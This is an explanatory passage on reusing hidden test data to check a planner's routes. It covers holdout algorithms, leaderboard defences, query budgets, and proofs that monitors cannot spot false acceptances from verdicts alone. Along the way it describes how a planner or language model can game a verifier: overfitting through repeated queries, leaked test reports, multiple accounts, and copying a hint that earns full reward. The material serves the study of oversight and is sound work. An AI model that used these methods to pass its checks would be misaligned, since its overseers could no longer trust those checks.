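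*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule. If b bits are enough to describe all the earlier answers, and any analysis fixed in advance goes wrong with probability at most β, then the analysis the analyst chooses after seeing those answers goes wrong with probability at most 2ᵇβ.

With 10,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, the margin of error grows from 1.4 percentage points for one route fixed in advance to 3.0 points for a route chosen after 20 verdicts. If the verifier returned 20 scores with five decimal places each, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of scores, and the margin would be 10.8 points.

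*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) applies the same reasoning outside statistics, to programs that keep a running summary of incoming data while an adversary chooses new data after seeing the summaries. If the rounded summary changes only a few times, few output sequences are possible. The designer can then make failure on each fixed stream so unlikely that, by the union bound, the program is unlikely to fail on any stream the adversary could produce.

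### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm uses a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can see. For each query, it does the following:

1. It calculates the query's average on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget B.
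4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The analyst could have calculated the training average without help, so in step 2 it learns only that the two averages are close.

In the warehouse, the engineers could give the planner 10,000 scenarios and hide another 10,000. For the route with the lucky time slots, the estimated risk would be 1.1% on the planner's scenarios and about 2% on the hidden ones. With a threshold of half a percentage point, Thresholdout would probably detect the gap and return a noisy value near 2%.

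Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, as long as the analyst overfits the training set fewer than about n² times. They also ran an experiment with 10,000 examples each in the training and holdout sets. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from a vote of up to 500 of the strongest. With 500 attributes, the classifier's measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes carried some real information about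 the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The threshold and noise in this experiment were lower than the proof requires, and its guarantee holds only with a lot of data. Suppose an operator wants answers to 1,000 queries within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, the holdout set needs about 17 million data points. Using new data for every query would take about 530,000 in total.

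In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that, in general, the proven error bounds are better than those from using new data for every query only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. But Thresholdout may work better than its proven bound guarantees. With 5,000 data points, the most damaging attack they tried caused much less error than even their improved bound allows.

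In an alternative called Guess and Check, the analyst submits a guessed answer with a margin of error. If the holdout set supports the guess, the algorithm confirms it. If not, the algorithm returns a rounded answer from the holdout set and requires stronger evidence for later guesses, because each correction increases the number of possible transcripts of the interaction. In experiments, its guarantees were orders of magnitude better than the worst-case bounds. They were also better than those from using new data for every query, even with modest sample sizes.

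### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt use this in an algorithm called the Ladder. If a submission beats the best published score by more than a step η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score, so the competitor can't tell how far the submission fell short.

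Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. A transcript is therefore just a record of when each improvement came and what the new score was. For k submissions there are at most about

(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)

transcripts. A larger step allows fewer transcripts but makes the published score less precise. The best compromise keeps the error in the best score below a multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, the calculation gives an error of at most about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. This is a loose guarantee, but it hardly depends on the number of submissions.

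Cohen and colleagues showed that a deterministic mechanism that has to answer every query accurately can fail after about n log n queries. This result doesn't apply to the Ladder, which is also deterministic but gives no information about most submissions.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that needs no fixed step and instead requires an improvement larger than typical chance variation. They attacked it with boosting, which combines many random submissions by majority vote. The attacker used only submissions that set a new record, because it learned nothing about the others. The final error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest single random submission. With their 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, that would be about 2.6 points, whereas the attack would gain about 11 points against a leaderboard that publishes every score. Each record makes the next one harder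 to set, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Although it withheld most scores, the Ladder also ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition almost exactly as Kaggle had.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later found another attack that does seriously bias the Ladder. Adding noise to the comparisons and the published scores stops this attack. It also lowers the proven error bound from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of eight.

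Publishing only improvements protects a verifier less when it scores several criteria at once. If it reports separate margins for speed, load and distance from people, many more routes can be the best in some respect. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number reaches a multiple of log k, where k is the number of queries, the data must grow in proportion to √k, as it does for general adaptive queries.

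They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. In one version, the attacker saw the score on each criterion, but only for submissions that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every criterion. The largest gap between scores on the reused test data and on separate data, measured at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 8.4 points over the four benchmarks. It was 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. They leave open how often ordinary development causes such gaps. An operator can avoid the extra risk of showing separate scores by combining all the criteria into a single verdict.

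### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues reduce the Ladder's answer to one bit, so the AI agent learns only whether its new model beat the best one so far. In their main setting, the agent gets at most 50 queries and the process stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so which of the other 49 queries produced the second improvement determines the transcript up to that point. The table shows how the margin of error grows for a validation set of 5,000 examples, with 95% confidence in all seven intervals together.

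| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

The number of transcripts grows 14-million-fold, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number. A sharper formula for classification reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five datasets where it applied. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points and always within the margins.

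On all eight datasets, agents given less information produced models that matched or slightly beat those of agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest this is because the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect without exact scores. Exact scores might matter more for a planner that adjusts a braking point by centimetres.

### REUSE

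Some AI systems improve themselves by repeatedly changing their own code and testing each change on the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, an algorithm that decides which changes to keep. In each round, the system proposes K changes. REUSE tests each changed version and the current one on the same hidden tasks, and counts only the tasks on which exactly one of the two succeeds. If a change makes no real difference, either version is equally likely to win such a task. REUSE calculates how likely the observed number of wins would be by luck. Among the changes for which this probability is low enough, it keeps the one with the largest measured gain. The system is told which change was kept, if any, but sees no scores.

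The required probability depends on how many decision histories were possible. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. In round t, after p promotions, the promotions could have come in any of C(t − 1, p) combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time. REUSE therefore gives each comparison an error allowance of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

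The last power of K includes the candidates in the current round. The factors with t and p ensure that the allowances for all possible comparisons, in every round and history, add up to at most α. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance is 0.16% in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it is about 4 in 10¹⁶. This sounds impossible to meet, but long winning streaks quickly become very unlikely by luck. If the two versions differ on 1,000 tasks, the new one has to win about 550 of them in the first case and 630 in the second. (REUSE uses part of the allowance to calculate a guaranteed minimum improvement, and these figures assume that part is half.)

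Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that used a language model to improve a program for classifying forest land. They ran each method 30 times, with 200 rounds per run. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. These are some of the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final improvement |
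|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Test corrected for the number of comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The share of false promotions fell from as much as 20.7%, for the population-based search, to 0%. REUSE made far fewer promotions than the unprotected rules, but its final system was about as good as the best one they produced.

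The experiment is weaker evidence that counting histories was necessary. The rule that ignored adaptivity and corrected only for the number of comparisons also made no false promotions. With 10,000 evaluation examples, it nearly matched REUSE's final improvement (6.90 points compared with 7.19). The allowances also can't explain why REUSE did so much better with 2,000 examples, because with eight candidates per round, its allowance is smaller than the other rule's from the first promotion onwards. Sun and colleagues say a system may pick one candidate on development data before each test, which gives a larger allowance, but other differences in the search may also have mattered.

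Two papers apply similar counts to AI agents. *VERSE* (2026) bounds overfitting by the number of values an agent's feedback can take. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts the histories that could have led to each accepted update of a coding agent.

### A query budget for plans

The same counting gives a query budget for a verifier of plans, though this application of the principle is unpublished. The closest published result is in *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018), which studies a scientist testing hypotheses on hidden data. The scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passes, and stops after a set number of passes.

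The budget rests on two assumptions. First, the probability that the verifier falsely accepts any fixed plan must be at most ε, where the randomness comes from accidents in how the engineers built the model. This is stronger than a base error rate of ε, which is only an average over plans from D. Second, the planner must learn about those accidents only from verdicts.

For example, suppose the specification allows an overrun in at most 1.5% of trips, and the world model's only error is sampling error in the 10,000 scenarios the engineers stored. The verifier accepts a route only if it overruns in 78 or fewer of those scenarios. An unsafe route would overrun in more than 150 on average, so its chance of passing is below one in a billion, and we can use ε = 10⁻⁹.

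Suppose the planner may submit up to k plans, but checking stops at the first acceptance. Every query then follows only rejections, so we can list the planner's possible queries by imagining that we answer "reject" every time and writing down what it submits next. The list has k plans, so the chance of a false acceptance is at most kε. For k = 1,000 this is 10⁻⁶, the same limit as for blind search, even though the planner can adapt to every rejection.

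If checking continues after one acceptance and stops at the second, more histories are possible. Before query i, either the verifier has accepted nothing or it has accepted exactly one of the i − 1 earlier plans. That makes i histories, each leading to one possible plan. Over 1,000 queries, the list has

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 plans,

and the risk is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴. In general, if checking stops at acceptance number a, the limit is

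ε × [C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) + … + C(k, a)].

| Checking stops at | Possible plans | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st acceptance | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2nd acceptance | 500,500 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3rd acceptance | about 167 million | 0.17 |
| 4th acceptance | about 42 billion | above 1, so no guarantee |

Nakkiran and Błasiok use the simpler limit kᵃε, which is the same for one acceptance, about twice as high for two and six times as high for three. When the limit is above 1, this argument no longer rules out a false acceptance, though one may still be unlikely.

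### Paying for more acceptances

A warehouse needs more than three routes. When the budget runs out, the engineers can draw new scenarios and start a new count, but the risks of the separate counts add up. They can also store more scenarios from the start, which lowers ε. Suppose the verifier accepts a route only if its estimated risk is at most 0.75%, which is half the limit. The following numbers of scenarios keep the total risk of a false acceptance below one in a million over 1,000 queries.

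| Acceptances before checking stops | Hidden scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,900 |
| 10 | 29,000 |
| 100 | 144,000 |
| No limit | 303,000 |

The last row covers all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of verdicts and requires about 300 scenarios per verdict. Drawing new scenarios for every query would take about 8.9 million in total, so reusing hidden ones saves a lot of simulation. However, adding more scenarios can't correct a wrong friction value.

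### Counting only surprises

An acceptance enlarges the list of possible plans only when the planner couldn't have predicted it. Suppose the planner has its own set of scenarios, as in Thresholdout, and uses them to predict each verdict before submitting a route. The planner learns nothing new about the hidden scenarios from a verdict that matches its prediction. The operator can therefore limit the number of wrong predictions instead of the number of acceptances. If checking stops at the first wrong prediction, the planner's queries again form a single list of k plans, and the risk is at most kε however many routes the verifier accepts.

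Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate lets an analyst submit any yes-or-no test of the holdout set and returns the answer. It stops after m tests or B answers of "yes", whichever comes first. If every test fixed in advance would return "yes" with probability at most β, a test chosen in light of earlier answers does so with probability at most about mᴮβ. The analyst must choose tests that rarely return "yes", such as whether a result on the training set fails to hold up on the holdout set.

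The planner would use up such a budget fastest by querying routes near the acceptance limit. With 10,000 scenarios and a limit of 78 overruns, a route with a true risk of 0.2% will almost certainly pass, so the planner can predict its verdict. A route with a true risk of 0.8% is also safe but passes only about 43% of the time, depending on which scenarios the engineers drew. A planner that uses bisection to look for the limit would exhaust the budget quickly, because it deliberately chooses queries whose verdicts it can't predict.

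Sometimes no limit on surprises is necessary. Suppose any fixed plan has a probability of at most ε of being wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected. Until the first wrong verdict, the planner submits the same plans it would submit to a perfect verifier, so the chance of at least one wrong verdict in k queries is at most kε. This holds even if the planner can't predict the verdicts and the verifier accepts hundreds of plans.

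A table of a million simulation results stored under secret 50-bit fingerprints would meet this condition, because a fixed route outside the table has less than a one in a billion chance of sharing a fingerprint with a stored route. The verifier with the limit of 78 overruns doesn't meet it, because the limit makes false acceptances rare by rejecting many safe routes, and which safe routes it rejects depends on the stored scenarios.

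## What can query limits not protect against?

A query budget limits the chance of a false acceptance only under three conditions, each of which can fail while the planner stays within budget. The planner must learn about the verifier's errors only from its verdicts. The operator must count every query that uses those verdicts. The errors must also be accidental, so that a plan chosen without seeing any verdicts has at most an ε chance of being falsely accepted.

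### Information from outside the verdicts

With the earlier budget of 1,000 queries, which ends at the first acceptance, and an ε of one in a billion, the risk of a false acceptance is at most one in a million. But suppose an engineer leaves a test report where the planner can read it, and the report gives one route's estimated risk on the 10,000 hidden scenarios. That estimate has about 10,000 possible values, and the planner may submit a different list of routes for each. By the counting rule of Dwork and colleagues, each leaked bit doubles the limit on the risk of a false acceptance, so this estimate raises the limit about 10,000-fold, to one in 100. A second leaked estimate would raise it above 1, without the planner making any extra queries.

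A copy of the world model or a log of executed plans can reveal much more, again without a single query.

A planner may also share the model's errors without having seen any part of it. If engineers train the planner and a learned world model on the same recordings, a gap in the recordings affects both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, independent guesses would match only a third of the time, though some of the gap may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting. Such a planner submits an unsafe route because it has made the same mistake as the model,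 and the probability that the verifier falsely accepts its first query may be far above ε.

### New accounts and fresh starts

Suppose checking stops after the first acceptance, and the operator restarts the planner with another 1,000 queries against the same hidden scenarios. If the planner keeps nothing from the first run, the risks of the two runs add up to two in a million. But it may have notes from the first run, like those Claude Code saved in the recitation study. That run could have ended in about 1,000 ways, and each could lead to a different list of routes in the second. The upper limit on the total risk is then about one in 1,000, and a third run raises it above 1. The operator therefore has to keep one query count for each set of scenarios, however many planners or sessions use it.

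Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, studied the same weakness in the Ladder, which publishes a competitor's score only when it beats that competitor's previous best. A new account has no previous best, so the Ladder always publishes its first score. A competitor who opens a new account for each submission therefore sees every score, and the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, the coin-flip attack using new accounts reached a leaderboard score of roughly 80% with about 1,000 submissions.

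For M accounts, k submissions and n labels, Zheng proves that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to

(M log k / n)^(1/3).

This bound rises by only a quarter when submissions increase from 1,000 to a million, but it doubles with eight accounts instead of one. It may be pessimistic, since Zheng found no attack that reaches it.

Competitors have exceeded such limits by using multiple accounts. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit of two a week would have allowed fewer than 50. The organisers said that testing many similar systems could give a small but potentially significant advantage, and asked the team not to submit anything for a year.

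Sometimes the organiser permits the extra attempts. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people vote between answers from two anonymous AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that competes on the leaderboard, want Chatbot Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

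Limits per account are also hard to enforce. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and new accounts replaced the ones it banned. Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and similar requests. The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than find a verifier's errors, but a verifier's operator could likewise link accounts that submit closely related plans and apply one limit to their combined queries.

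### What the Ladder's published scores reveal

The Ladder can leak too much information even to a competitor with one account. Whenever the published score improves, the competitor learns that the latest submission fits the hidden data better than any earlier one. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) showed how much this can matter when data are scarce. It simulated a competition with 120 samples, about 40 of which were used for the leaderboard. Each sample had 1,000 measurements, none related to the quantity competitors had to predict.

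The attacker tried the measurements one at a time and kept the one that set the last record. It then looked for a second to add, and so on. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error was about 0.4 on the leaderboard, but its expected error on the final data was still close to 1, the score of a useless model. This doesn't contradict the proof for the Ladder, which covers scores between 0 and 1 and guarantees very little with 40 samples. But a planner could use the same method on a verifier that publishes its best safety margin, by building on each route change that sets a new record.

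Chaibub Neto and colleagues made the records harder to spot by calculating each published score from random resamples of the hidden data. An attacker who can resubmit the same model many times can average this noise away, so the researchers would still limit submissions and reject repeats. They suggest that an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder, or 300 with their version.

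### Errors the planner already knows about

A query budget slows down a planner that has to search for the model's errors, but not one that already knows where they are. If there is a 1% chance that the planner has read the contractors' invoice for aisle twelve and will use what it learned, the risk of a false acceptance is at least 1%, and at most about 1% + kε for a budget of k queries. If ε is one in a billion, cutting the budget from 1,000 queries to one lowers the upper limit only from 1.0001% to 1.0000001%.

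Omissions are especially easy to know about in advance because they often result from a decision about what to include rather than an unlucky measurement. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examines automatic checkers for AI agents that operate apps and workplace software. Some of these checkers confirm that an agent has done its task but not that it left other data alone. The paper mentions a report, based on reading one checker's code, that an agent told to delete a record could also delete unrelated records and still pass. An agent that had read the same code could find this out without making any queries.

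In the warehouse, the specification might forbid blocking fire doors while the map omits one of them. A planner that has seen the building's evacuation plan can get a false acceptance with its first query, however unlikely it was that the engineers would forget the door.

### Why verdicts can't show which acceptances are false

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no monitor can be guaranteed to spot false acceptances from verdicts alone, for example from a sudden rise in the acceptance rate. They study a language model that learns from a fixed verifier, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q).

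Training increases p, whatever happens to q. If p rises from 80% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the model earns more reward, but its correct responses fall from 56% to 49.5%. Moya and colleagues work out when q grows in an idealised form of training that follows the exact direction of increasing reward. Let G, H and N stand for correct, falsely accepted and rejected responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that group more likely. Then q grows exactly when

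(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it increases with q, because false acceptances contribute more to each update when they are more common. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false acceptances over correct responses. It can also be negative, and large enough to outweigh the second term. In one set of simulations, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

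To show that a monitor can't detect the problem, Moya and colleagues compare two possible worlds with the same verifier and the same initial model. In one world every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are wrong. If the model is trained with the same random numbers in both worlds, it writes the same first response and gets the same verdict, so the training program makes the same update. The second response is then the same, and so on. The records match at every step, even if they include all the model's weights and gradients.

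The record therefore has the same probability distribution, averaged over the random numbers, whether or not false acceptances exist. A monitor that uses only this record raises the alarm equally often in either case, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some acceptances are false doesn't reveal which ones. If the accepted responses include both correct and wrong ones, swapping the two labels gives a second possible world with the same record. A monitor's judgement of any accepted response therefore has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two worlds. For the same reason, no training method that uses only the record can guarantee to make false acceptances rarer without making correct responses rarer. A change that achieves this in one world makes correct responses rarer in the other, without reducing false acceptances. Keeping the model close to its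 initial version, a common precaution, can't provide the guarantee either.

The proof covers adaptive queries, so a longer transcript doesn't help. In the warehouse example, the floor is rough everywhere in one world and has a smooth patch in aisle twelve in the other. Limiting queries can delay when the planner discovers the patch, but the operator needs independent evidence about the floor to correct the model.

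A monitor can still succeed if it has information about the task that doesn't come from the verdicts. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic will see that "python" is not the answer to a sum.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) measured how misleading verdicts were in one system. A small language model answered school mathematics problems, an inexpensive model checked the answers, and the small model was retrained on corrections from a stronger one. In every round, the checker estimated that about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. Without retraining, it stayed near 13%, so retraining made the answers worse without affecting the checker's estimate.

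### Correcting a planner with audits

An *audit* determines whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust the model's training. The simplest adjustment reduces the probability of the false acceptances that audits find, but it can also make correct responses less likely, because the same weights produce both. Their *projected audit correction* removes the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. For small training steps, any probability taken from false acceptances then goes almost entirely to correct responses.

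If the audits cover every false acceptance the model might produce, and the adjustment stays effective, the share of false acceptances at time t satisfies

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the adjustment, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's rewards push q up. The effect of the initial share fades, but some false acceptances may remain as long as the verifier rewards them.

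Auditors need to check only a sample of responses. If they check each accepted response with probability 1/4, the training program can count each false acceptance they find as four. The adjustment is then right on average, although individual updates are noisier.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model had already been trained on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The table gives averages over five runs, each with 320 training responses.

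| Training | Accepted | Correct | Falsely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verdicts only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

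With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five of the 20 rounds using the projected correction, compared with 65.6% using the simple correction.

The warehouse would be a harder case than this experiment, where more than half the accepted answers were wrong from the start, the hint offered an easy shortcut in every prompt, and the audits were always right. If only 1.25 in a million accepted routes are unsafe, 72 random audits have about a 0.009% chance of finding one. The chance is higher if the planner brakes as late as the verifier allows. If each route passes one of the 200 crossings, chosen at random, 72 audits would include the crossing in aisle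 twelve about 30% of the time, and it would take about 600 audits for a 95% chance of including it.

Auditors should therefore sample the planner's current plans, not an old test set. Gupta and Joshi note that most published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of responses. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of answers from the trained models themselves. One of the paper's authors checked 101 accepted answers and found 99 valid. With a sample this small, though, the true rate of false acceptances could be as high as 7%.

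### What limits cost an honest planner

Bare verdicts lack information that would help a planner find good plans. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares two rewards for training language models to write code that a checker can prove correct. One reward depended only on whether the whole proof succeeded, while the other gave credit for each part that succeeded. Partial credit raised the success rate from 71.0% to 93.5% for writing code, but only from 75.2% to 76.7% for repairing the annotations that a proof relies on. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt at a problem fails.

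Counterexamples can help even more. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out a hidden rule for which strings of text to accept. Whenever a model proposed a wrong rule, the verifier returned strings on which the rule failed. This raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 3.2% to 38.1% for one kind of task and from 38.9% to 74.1% for another.

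Detailed feedback can also mislead a model. In an experiment from *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a language model judged whether 32 programs had certain properties. When it received the raw output of a program checker, its correct judgements rose from 12.7 to 22 on average, but its wrong ones rose from 1 to 7. A fixed procedure that used the checker and also ran the programs got 26 right and left the other six undecided.

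Counterexamples from hidden scenarios also use up much of the budget. Naming one of 10,000 scenarios where a route fails reveals as much as the leaked risk estimate did. The operator can avoid this by taking counterexamples only from scenarios the planner may see and keeping the hidden ones for the final verdict. For some tasks, returning only the verdict may sacrifice very little, as with Bertran and colleagues' agents.

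A strict limit on acceptances also blocks useful plans. If the warehouse needs a new route for each of 500 trips a day, it will use up three acceptances in less than ten minutes. The operator can allow more acceptances by making the verifier more cautious, but the verifier will then reject more safe routes, as it did with the limit of 78 overruns. Chaibub Neto and colleagues similarly complain that submission limits and rounded scores in competitions make it harder for honest entrants to improve their models.

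### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | What it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget | One count across all accounts and restarts | Searches that use verdicts to find accidental errors | Errors the planner learns about in other ways |
| New simulated scenarios | A simulator and enough computing power | Plans that suit the stored scenarios by luck | Errors in the simulator |
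| Audits | A reliable way to find out what a plan would really do | False acceptances that the planner produces often | Rare false acceptances |
| Repair | A known error and the correct value | Every plan that depends on that error | Errors that nobody has found |

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) tests whether gains found in a long search hold up on new data. An AI agent ran three separate searches, with 661 experiments in total, for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. On the data used in the search, the three resulting methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then collected data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each method on them once. The first two methods still beat the average, by 5.5% and 19%, but the third was 9% worse. These differences are uncertain because the new data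 cover only 36 quarters. The language model behind the agent may also have learned about those years in its training, even though the agent's files didn't include the new data.

New simulated scenarios would catch the route with the lucky time slots, but not the patch in aisle twelve. Random audits could easily miss the patch too, so the engineers would do better to choose their test drives the way Aguilar Martín chose the trusted planner's games.

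Moya and colleagues' correction changes only the planner, so the verifier would still accept the same unsafe routes from another planner. Correcting the verifier's friction value protects against every planner, but the operator also has to recheck all the routes the verifier has already accepted, because the robot can keep driving an unsafe one without another query.
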